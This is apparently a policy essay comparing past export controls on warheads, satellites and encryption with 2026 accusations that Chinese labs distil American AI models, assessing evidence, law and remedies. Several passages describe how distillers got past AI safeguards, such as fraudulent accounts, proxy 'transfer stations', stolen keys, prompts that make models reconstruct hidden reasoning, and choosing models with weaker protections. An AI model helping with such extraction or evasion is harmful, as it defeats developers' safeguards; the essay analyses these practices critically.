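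They also found an error in the committee's account of China's intentions. The committee had cited a Chinese policy slogan as proof that the whole civilian economy existed to serve the army. According to the critique, the slogan applied only to state-owned military factories, which produced about 5% of industrial output. The critics were not neutral, since the committee had accused laboratories like Livermore of lax security. May had run Livermore, and one of the four still worked there. They conceded that secret evidence might support some of the committee's claims.

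Later events fit the cautious version better. The committee had warned that China could deploy its new mobile missile, the DF-31, as early as 2002, but it entered service around 2006. China eventually built a much larger and more modern arsenal. This shows that it had the ambition the committee described, but not that the stolen information was decisive.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Suspicion over the W-88 fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts for copying secret weapons data onto tapes. They never charged him with giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail, where, according to Democracy Now!, he was shackled and held in solitary confinement. In September 2000 prosecutors dropped all but one count, and Lee pleaded guilty to mishandling classified data. Judge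 James Parker apologized to him and said that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation", according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*.

The government still had a serious complaint against Lee, who admitted a felony. FBI director Louis Freeh argued in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* that the plea was the best way to learn what had happened to the data. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case*, the judge asked why officials had ignored an offer from Lee's lawyers, shortly before the indictment, to have him take a lie detector test about the tapes. Accepting that offer could have answered the same question sooner, without jailing Lee for nine months.

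The alarm affected people whom nobody had individually accused. Johnston and colleagues complained that the committee had treated essentially all Chinese visitors as potential spies, which also cast suspicion on Asian-born staff at American companies. China postponed or cancelled joint work with the American laboratories on verifying a nuclear test ban, although Washington had proposed the work and counterintelligence officers had supervised it.

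### Commercial satellites

Two American companies, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate failed Chinese launches and passed technical information to China without the government's approval. Congress reacted in 1998, before the committee had finished its work, by moving all commercial satellites, which the Commerce Department had regulated since 1996, back to the State Department's munitions list. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) then applied to a television satellite much as they did to a missile, even if the buyer was an ally.

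American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). An earlier bureau survey put lost foreign sales at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. Companies estimated total losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts, and some American firms turned down foreign orders because they could not work out which rules applied.

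These figures are uncertain because they came from companies that wanted looser rules, and nobody can directly observe lost sales. The Aerospace Industries Association's figure, which Breaking Defense quoted, was far higher, at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009. Hoffner (2020) pointed out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while the same controls still applied. The industry counts revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the high share of 1996–98 partly reflected satellites sold under the previous munitions controls. The collapse of the dot-com boom also bankrupted several American customers just as the share fell. Hoffner concluded that the rules imposed costs but that the loss of market share was a poor measure of them.

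The security benefit was small as well. The Departments of Defense and State wrote in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that munitions controls on commonly available satellites provided "no noticeable benefit to national security". Other countries sold similar equipment under lighter rules, and when foreign buyers avoided American parts, the US government knew less about what they were building. The departments still wanted some control, because ordinary satellites could give a less advanced country its first military communications or images. They proposed moving these satellites to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses.

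Congress agreed, and most of the change took effect in November 2014. The reform kept the ban on sales to China, which Hoffner thinks made it politically possible. Congress and the agencies had taken about 15 years to narrow a rule that Johnston and colleagues criticized within months of its taking effect. The United States eased space controls again in October 2024, according to the Office of Space Commerce.

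### Encryption

The government argued for controlling encryption on the grounds that intelligence agencies depend on intercepting communications. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why even weak encryption troubled the agencies. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption marks them as interesting, but if many are, the agency must store far more than it can read. Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, and Landau both worked for a computer company that wanted looser rules, but they took this concern seriously.

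Until the 1990s, US law treated nearly all encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a licence for each product and customer, and officials could refuse the licence even if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. In 1992 the NSA and industry agreed on easier approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, which a personal computer of the time could search in about a month. The American encryption standard of 1977 used 56-bit keys, which made it about 65,000 ($2^{16}$) times harder to break.

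Copying mattered little, because researchers had published the main ideas in the 1970s. British government mathematicians had discovered public-key cryptography in secret a few years before the Americans did. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, noted that several studies had found hundreds of foreign encryption products. Officials then argued that these products were inferior, a claim he dismissed as nonsense.

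The legal objections to the export controls were about free speech. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing encryption programs was freely exportable but that a diskette with the same programs was a defence article. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for source code violated the First Amendment. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government issued new regulations before it could decide.

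The economic objection was that foreign companies would sell the encryption that American companies could not. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned that strict controls threatened the American lead in encryption, Tech Monitor reported. The committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), also argued against the controls on security grounds, urging the government to promote widespread encryption because businesses, citizens and the government itself needed protection from spies and criminals.

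The controls had weakened that protection at home. Software companies earned more than half their revenue abroad and disliked making two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weak one too. Diffie and Landau thought the government came to value this effect because Congress would never have restricted encryption inside the country. The controls therefore helped government eavesdroppers, probably for most of a decade, but the public cannot judge how much because the benefit remains secret. In January 2000 the government allowed most exports of strong encryption after a technical review.

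The weak ciphers outlasted the rules that had produced them. Programmers had built "export-grade" options into the software that protects web traffic, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers described an attack called Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message to request the export-grade option. The website then uses that option, and the browser cannot detect the change because the website's digital signature doesn't cover the choice of cipher. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break such a connection in about a minute. In April 2015, 8.4% of the million most popular websites that used encryption still accepted the weak option, and most shared the same mathematical settings, so one week's work exposed about 7%. Threatpost counted two more attacks of this type, FREAK and DROWN,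 within a year of March 2015.

### The four questions compared

The satellite controls need a row of their own, because the evidence about them differs from the evidence about warheads.

| Item | Was the threat real? | Did copying matter more than invention? | Could governments control it? | What did control cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Yes, and grave | Probably, at least for speed | Partly, through parts and suppliers | Some sales, and friction with an ally |
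| Warhead designs | Yes, but Congress overstated it | Nobody could determine | Only while they stayed secret | Lost exchanges and harm to innocent people |
| Commercial satellites | Modest for common types | No, other countries made them | Not by one country alone | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, by firms' estimates |
| Strong encryption | Yes, for eavesdropping | No, the ideas were public | Only for a time | Weaker security at home, with flaws until 2015 |

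Controls worked best when the item needed rare physical parts that few countries could supply, regardless of how frightening it was. Governments did least about the most dangerous case, so a reader who knew only the Cox Report and encryption cases would wrongly learn to distrust every alarm.

### Where AI models fit

Stolen model weights are a finished product, so they are more useful to a thief than centrifuge drawings were to Libya. Distillation can point a developer towards methods that work, as information about the W-88 warhead may have done for China, but the developer still has to build the model. An AI laboratory can then test its work thousands of times a day, while China could make little use of a warhead design without a nuclear test.

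Like satellites, AI models have many civilian customers and foreign suppliers, so strict rules may drive buyers to a competitor. Open-weight models resemble PGP in that anyone can easily copy them. But one programmer wrote PGP, whereas training a frontier model takes a large company and thousands of advanced chips, which gives governments something physical to control. Encryption also mostly protects its users, while some model capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, would be dangerous in many people's hands.

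Policymakers most often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many liken advanced chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments can count and withhold. Hatz reports that proponents of the analogy acknowledge two limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model that escapes or that its developer releases has no direct nuclear parallel, because nobody can copy uranium.

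Other differences are political. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. AI is useful across the whole economy, so banning its spread would deny people far more than banning bombs does. Experts also still disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, and past failures to control nuclear technology offer lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Researchers in her review infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies also penetrated the wartime bomb project, which suggests that even extreme secrecy gives only a limited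 head start. These lessons seem sound, but Hatz's selection favours the analogy because she included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case.

She also values the comparison because it makes radical proposals such as an international monopoly on the most powerful computers respectable. This advantage is more doubtful, because likening AI to the bomb can persuade people to consider cooperation, but it can equally persuade them to accept secrecy and emergency powers before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

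## What distillation gives a foreign lab

American intelligence agencies could not determine how much stolen warhead secrets had helped China. Distillation raises the same question about AI, but here researchers could answer it by repeating the training and measuring the result. Little work of that kind is public, and most of the debate relies on company records and expert guesses. The case for treating distillation as a security threat usually depends on five claims:

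1. Chinese laboratories distil American models on a large scale.
2. Distillation gives them frontier capability that they would otherwise lack or reach much later.
3. The models they train this way lack the safeguards of the originals.
4. The practice is theft.
5. The proposed remedies would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

Public evidence strongly supports the claim about scale. It supports the rest much less well.

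### How much distillation takes place

Three American companies made accusations of distillation in February 2026. Google had counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had got around its access restrictions. Anthropic gave the most detail, tracing its 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those exchanges were split very unevenly between companies, and Anthropic reported higher numbers in a second account in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

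| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and details of the infrastructure behind the traffic. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic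 to it within 24 hours.

Nobody outside the company can check these counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on rivalry with China, repeated Anthropic's figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but labelled them as allegations that no one had independently verified. OpenAI published even less when it described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot without offering hard evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that each common method of adversarial distillation also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

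Even an accurate count of exchanges would not measure how many training examples a lab obtained. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Z.ai, which used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. According to the same report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training, but part of this activity was closer to secretly reselling Claude than to distilling it.

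There is no good reason to doubt that large-scale distillation happens. Several competing companies have reported it, and Chinese researchers describe smaller examples in their own papers. But the exact totals, and each laboratory's share of them, depend on Anthropic's own account.

### Whether it transfers frontier capability

Nathan Lambert, the open-model developer who objected to the phrase "distillation attacks", published the best-known estimate of how much data the February campaigns could have yielded in Interconnects. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the roughly 16 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. His institute had fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion. He concluded that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have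 a negligible effect.

On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But Anthropic has not published token counts, and the assumed length could be far off. An agent working through a task may also resend much of the same text with each request, so the amount of distinct material could be much smaller.

Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial, because developers now make more use of reinforcement learning. They usually fine-tune a base model on example answers first, and distilled answers are useful for this. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a test or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This stage relies mostly on the model's own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. As developers do more reinforcement learning,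 fine-tuning accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the effect of distillation is falling. He thinks it helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. A set of good answers gets the model started, but the laboratory still has to go through a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning.

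Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, reached a similar view. He calls distilled answers "cold-start" data, which gives a model enough initial success for reinforcement learning to build on. DeepSeek had already shown with an early version of R1 that a model could learn to reason without such data, though less efficiently. Chinese laboratories could also pay experts at home to write out solutions, as American developers do at a cost of billions of dollars. Beren thinks the Chinese laboratories distil because it's cheaper and easier.

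Both men know the work at first hand, but they also have a stake in it, because Zyphra and Lambert's institute distil other developers' models and restrictions could make that harder.

The newsletter Interconnected, whose author had recently visited most of China's leading labs, also described distillation as a shortcut to data. It predicted that losing access would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies such as Moonshot, because labs inside large technology groups have their own data. Anthropic's September figures don't fit this prediction well, because Alibaba is one of China's largest technology groups and sent by far the most traffic.

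The best quantitative case for a large effect comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It examined DeepSeek's training of smaller Qwen models on answers from its own R1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% and 33.8% on the same tests. About 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of training, so the Chinese laboratories probably collected more than they needed.

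Epoch AI estimated from this and other patchy evidence that distillation could reduce the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold, but doubted that the reduction reached tenfold. Anthropic alone had spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so on these figures distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. That would still greatly help a company that cannot buy enough chips. However, the Qwen students were fairly weak models learning from a much stronger one, and a laboratory already close to the frontier may gain less.

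Representative Pat Harrigan said that America's rivals could stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend" (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This implies a ten- to twentyfold saving, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

American developers have also run experiments. Anthropic says it found that distillation gives "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it published no figures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, summarised in O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), describes a test of student models. Students that learned from a model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than students that learned from summaries of it, even after some light reinforcement learning.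 This is good evidence that the hidden reasoning is valuable. But the test compared two kinds of distillation, so it doesn't show how either would compare with no distillation, or how much of the advantage would remain after the much heavier reinforcement learning that Lambert has in mind.

Comparing American and Chinese progress over time reveals little about how much distillation helps Chinese labs. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP, which published these approximate figures, warned that they cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

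The sceptics' argument is weaker on reinforcement learning. Beren says the hard part is building varied tasks and reliable ways to score them, which each laboratory must do for itself. But Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge answers. An American model can therefore speed up reinforcement learning even if none of its answers become training examples. Lambert replies that using the strongest models as graders is too expensive and imprecise to make much difference. Help with writing tasks is also closer to ordinary use of a coding assistant than to distillation, and another good model could provide much of it.

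Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories time and computing power, especially in fields that are new to them. The public evidence does not show that their progress would stop without it.

### Why the best model is not always the best teacher

Lambert reports that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model" rather than the strongest one a laboratory can reach. He says that developers of open reasoning models, including his own institute, have had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers, and that adding a good model's answers has sometimes made the student worse.

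Researchers don't fully understand why. A likely reason is that the student learns by predicting the teacher's text token by token. If a very capable teacher skips steps it doesn't need, a weaker student may learn to write similar-looking solutions without being able to do the missing work. Answers in an unfamiliar style can also interfere with what the student learned from its other data. A less capable teacher that spells out each step may be easier to learn from.

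This makes it harder to predict what a restriction would achieve. Keeping the newest American model away from Chinese laboratories would protect its most advanced skills, but an older model, or an open-weight one that anybody can download, might serve almost as well for much of the training. A model can also overtake the one it was distilled from. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, although he believes much of Sonnet's strength came from distilling Opus.

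### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing comparison is between a laboratory that distils an American frontier model and the same laboratory using its next-best option. To make this comparison, a research team could start with four copies of one strong base model. It would fine-tune the first on answers from a closed frontier model, the second on answers to the same prompts from the best open-weight model, and the third on the base model's own correct answers. The fourth would skip fine-tuning. The team would then give all four the same large amount of reinforcement learning and evaluate them on tasks that none had seen, including tests of dangerous biological and cyber skills.

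The team should measure how much extra computing power the other copies need to catch up with the first. If they need several times as much, distilling American models transfers a large advantage. If the copy that learned from an open-weight model needs little extra, cutting off access to American models would achieve little. Repeating the test with 150,000, 3 million and 100 million exchanges would show whether the biggest campaigns gained more than the small ones. The team should also try several base models and training methods, since the results of distillation depend on both.

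Such a test would be expensive, and an American developer would have to permit the use of its models' answers. CAISI is the natural body to run it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) has already urged CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models would give the same help.

Sokhansanj also argued in July that distillation might matter little, because DeepSeek had distilled far less than its rivals but was among China's strongest developers. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks as it had reported in February. The new traffic cannot explain models DeepSeek had already released, but it shows how little one can conclude from the campaigns that a single company happened to detect.

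### What happens to the safeguards

In February Anthropic thought distilled models "unlikely to retain" the original safeguards. By September it said they "do not transfer". This is true of account checks and filters, which run on the original developer's servers, but a distilled model could still learn refusals if its training data included them.

According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released its GLM 5.3 model, its researchers set security challenges and collected solutions from another American company's leading model. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable, but its safeguards degraded the results, so they moved to models whose protections they considered weaker. If this account is right, a Chinese laboratory deliberately sought cyber skills, and Fable's strong safeguards made those skills harder to collect.

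Claims that GLM 5.3 became more dangerous as a result, or that it lacks protections because of distillation, are inferences. Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything, but again Anthropic has not published the data. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article in favour of sanctions, cites research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safety training, but this does not establish how safe any particular Chinese model is.

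The safeguards argument should also compare distilled models with models that learned only from human experts, which would have no reliable refusals either until their developers trained them in. Chinese developers can add restrictions when they want to. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to steer its own models away from such subjects. If a distilled model gives dangerous help, its developer's choices are at least as much to blame as distillation. Distillation may still add the dangerous ability itself, so the argument again depends on how much capability it transfers.

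Military use is a separate concern, because an army would not want the refusals anyway. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications and found that institutions linked to the Chinese military had trained systems on American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). This is better evidence than a general warning about China's intentions, because the institutions' own researchers documented the practice. It does not show how much the outputs improved the systems.

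### Is it theft?

Toner told senators that the conduct breached the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Calling it theft in the legal sense requires identifying what property the distiller took. Sokhansanj considered the candidates and found most unconvincing.

Distillation collects a model's answers, which generally have no copyright because they have no human author. Changing that rule would let AI companies control text they did not write. Copyright can protect a developer's software, but distillation does not copy the software. Patents don't fit well either, and the American developers have not claimed that distillation infringes them.

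Trade secret law is more promising. The owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers fail this test because anyone with an account can get them. The closest precedent he discusses is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was public, but together they could reveal much of a private database. The case also involved alleged copying of software code, so he thinks it does not apply to distillation.

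He said the answer would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw "no evidence" of that. Two months later Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained this kind of material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption. Both companies had taken steps to hide this reasoning, so a trade-secret claim now looks stronger by Sokhansanj's test. A court would still have to decide whether the reasoning behind millions of separate answers is legally a trade secret. It would also have to decide whether the laboratories got it through misrepresentation, which federal law treats as an improper way to obtain a secret, or through reverse engineering, which the law allows.

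The other possible basis is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as governing which parts of a system a person may enter, not what they do with information they are already allowed to see, so breaking a company's terms is not usually enough. Sokhansanj thinks the law could apply to people who return under false identities after a company has cut them off. He compares them to the defendants in *United States v. Cuomo*, who used other people's credentials to extract records from a state website. The comparison is closest for the resellers who, according to Anthropic, use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

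Supporters of sanctions mostly reply that the government need not win this argument. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, does call the campaigns "IP theft at scale". It suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that penalises foreigners for serious trade-secret theft, but admits that treating extracted capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. Just Security prefers to avoid this problem by relying on the Commerce Department, which can restrict a company's access to American goods if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, without a court first finding theft.

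This is a sound legal answer, but it bases the penalty on a security risk while the accusation is theft. If the government punishes a company because of a security risk, it should have evidence of that risk, and calling the conduct theft doesn't provide any. American developers are also poorly placed to argue for a broad definition of theft, because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on their work without permission. "Fraud" is a more accurate word for using false accounts and stolen keys, and it applies regardless of who owns a model's answers.

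### Which remedies fit

A developer can act against distillation on its own, without proving how much a distiller gained. It can verify customers' identities, block suspicious requests and show summaries in place of full reasoning. OpenAI reported that in one internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But the test covered only attacks OpenAI thought of, and distillers adapt. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

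These defences make things harder for honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to see the agents' reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong. Identity checks also burden customers who have good reasons to want privacy.

Companies can detect more if they share information, since the same network of false accounts may use several American models at once. Antitrust law makes competitors hesitant to cooperate, and Sokhansanj proposes guidance that would let them exchange this information. In October Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of models and data. The proposal is modest and would be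 useful even if distillation matters less than the sponsors believe.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account security and hidden reasoning | Makes useful answers harder to collect | Distillers change accounts, and customers see less | In use |
| Information sharing | Exposes networks that use several models | Imposes no penalty | Partly in use, with a bill for voluntary standards |
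| Trade restrictions | Limit a distiller's access to chips | Subsidiaries and rented computing offer ways around them | Z.ai listed since 2025, for other reasons |
| Financial sanctions | Raise the cost for a company and its partners | Retaliation, and disruption for users | Treasury threatened them in July |

Just Security argues that if defences are the only response, distillers can gain much and risk almost nothing. It proposes three escalating steps. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which requires licences for exports to named organisations. The president would then declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of AI capabilities, and could forbid American cloud companies to rent the three laboratories computing power for training. If the laboratories still did not stop distilling, the government would block their property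 and ban nearly all dealings with them. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it.

The gradual approach is better than starting with the heaviest penalty, but Z.ai's case gives little reason to expect that the first step, adding a company to the Entity List, will deter others on its own. The government listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, according to Anthropic, the company was distilling Claude on a large scale. The case is imperfect evidence, since the listing was not a response to distillation and stopping distillation would not have removed it. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as Just Security acknowledges.

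In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. He expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. An advantage of his proposal is that officials could justify it with their best evidence, which is of false accounts and stolen credentials.

The most developed proposal in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), goes further. The bill, introduced on 15 April, would have the government identify and publicly list foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". Officials would have to decide within 210 days whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could block the property of any company identified. Officials could infer a company's purpose from factors such as the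 volume and timing of its requests.

As introduced, the bill defines an attack broadly enough to include a customer who uses a real name, pays for the service and breaks only the provider's term against training other models. Any foreign company that does this, even a start-up in Paris, could qualify as an "entity of concern", but an American company could not. Since AI companies write their own terms, they would in effect decide which foreign uses of their models the government may punish. Limiting the definition to fraud and the evasion of access controls would remove most of this problem.

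The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few additional people and companies. The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. The bill would require an assessment of the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, but it would not require officials to test how much capability distillation transfers before imposing sanctions.

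## Official accusations against Chinese labs, tested by intelligence standards

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have officials decide which foreign companies had attacked American models. Two government texts from 2026 give some idea of how well officials have supported such accusations so far. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory that named six Chinese companies. The eight questions drawn from the Iraq inquiries are a fair test of both texts because readers have to take much of them on trust, even though neither is a formal intelligence assessment.

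NSTM-4 contains little that anyone could check. According to Just Security, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He did not say whether the information came from spies, intercepted messages or the AI companies. Asia Times quoted his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which resembles the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic had reported two months earlier. According to The Decoder, he named no Chinese models, although he dismissed "supposedly open models" built on copied work. The memorandum mainly stated policy. The Next Web reported that it committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable.

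### What the agencies reported

The September advisory is far more specific. The NSA, CISA and FBI listed the American models that each company had used, usually with rough dates and the skills it wanted. StepFun, for example, collected answers from Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model at coding. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding assistant into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

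SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes further techniques from the advisory, including pools of employee accounts at StepFun and software that chose among routes by price and removed identifying data from requests. An American provider can see the requests that reach it, but not how a laboratory in Shanghai shares its subscriptions. Such details suggest that the agencies had their own sources.

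These specifics are useful because a provider can search its records for the patterns the agencies described, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and an accused company can dispute a particular claim. The advisory is also mainly a warning. Companies need to know what to look for before anyone can prove a case in court, and if a pattern is mistaken, they only waste some time searching. Sanctions based on a mistaken judgement would do much more harm, so the Treasury may need stronger evidence to impose them than a security team needs to start a search.

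The agencies compiled their lists less carefully than it appears. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counted 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled. But the agencies listed two of them twice: Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also appears under its nickname, "Nano Banana", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears with and without its "thinking" mode. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could download it and train on its answers without a false account or a proxy.

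### How many sources there are

The agencies did not separate what they collected themselves from what American companies told them. Some of their claims match Anthropic's February post, including those about MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts asking Claude to reconstruct its reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also relied on industry disclosures for their description of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts.

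In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that drew on the advisory. They wrote that "federal investigations" had found that Chinese developers used proxies and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. A reader might count Anthropic, the White House, three agencies and two committees as seven separate sources, although several of them may be drawing on the same traffic records. Western intelligence services had similarly relied on shared reports about Iraq.

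The records could still be accurate despite being repeated. Google and OpenAI reported campaigns against their own models, and StepFun does not appear in Anthropic's counts, so the case doesn't depend on one company. The agencies could make it clearer how strong the case is by marking each item as company data, their own collection or public information. This would reveal very little about their methods.

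### The word "core"

The agencies' most important judgement is that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. Their reason, given in one sentence, is that "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" indicate it. They infer the importance of distillation from the effort the companies put into it, but a company may work hard to evade a ban simply because evasion is cheaper than the alternative. Beren, the Zyphra researcher, explains Chinese distillation this way.

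The agencies' figures for scale are also imprecise. They cited "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six companies over almost two years, while DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs far less text, so the comparison does not refute the agencies' claims, but it does mean they needed evidence about results as well as volume.

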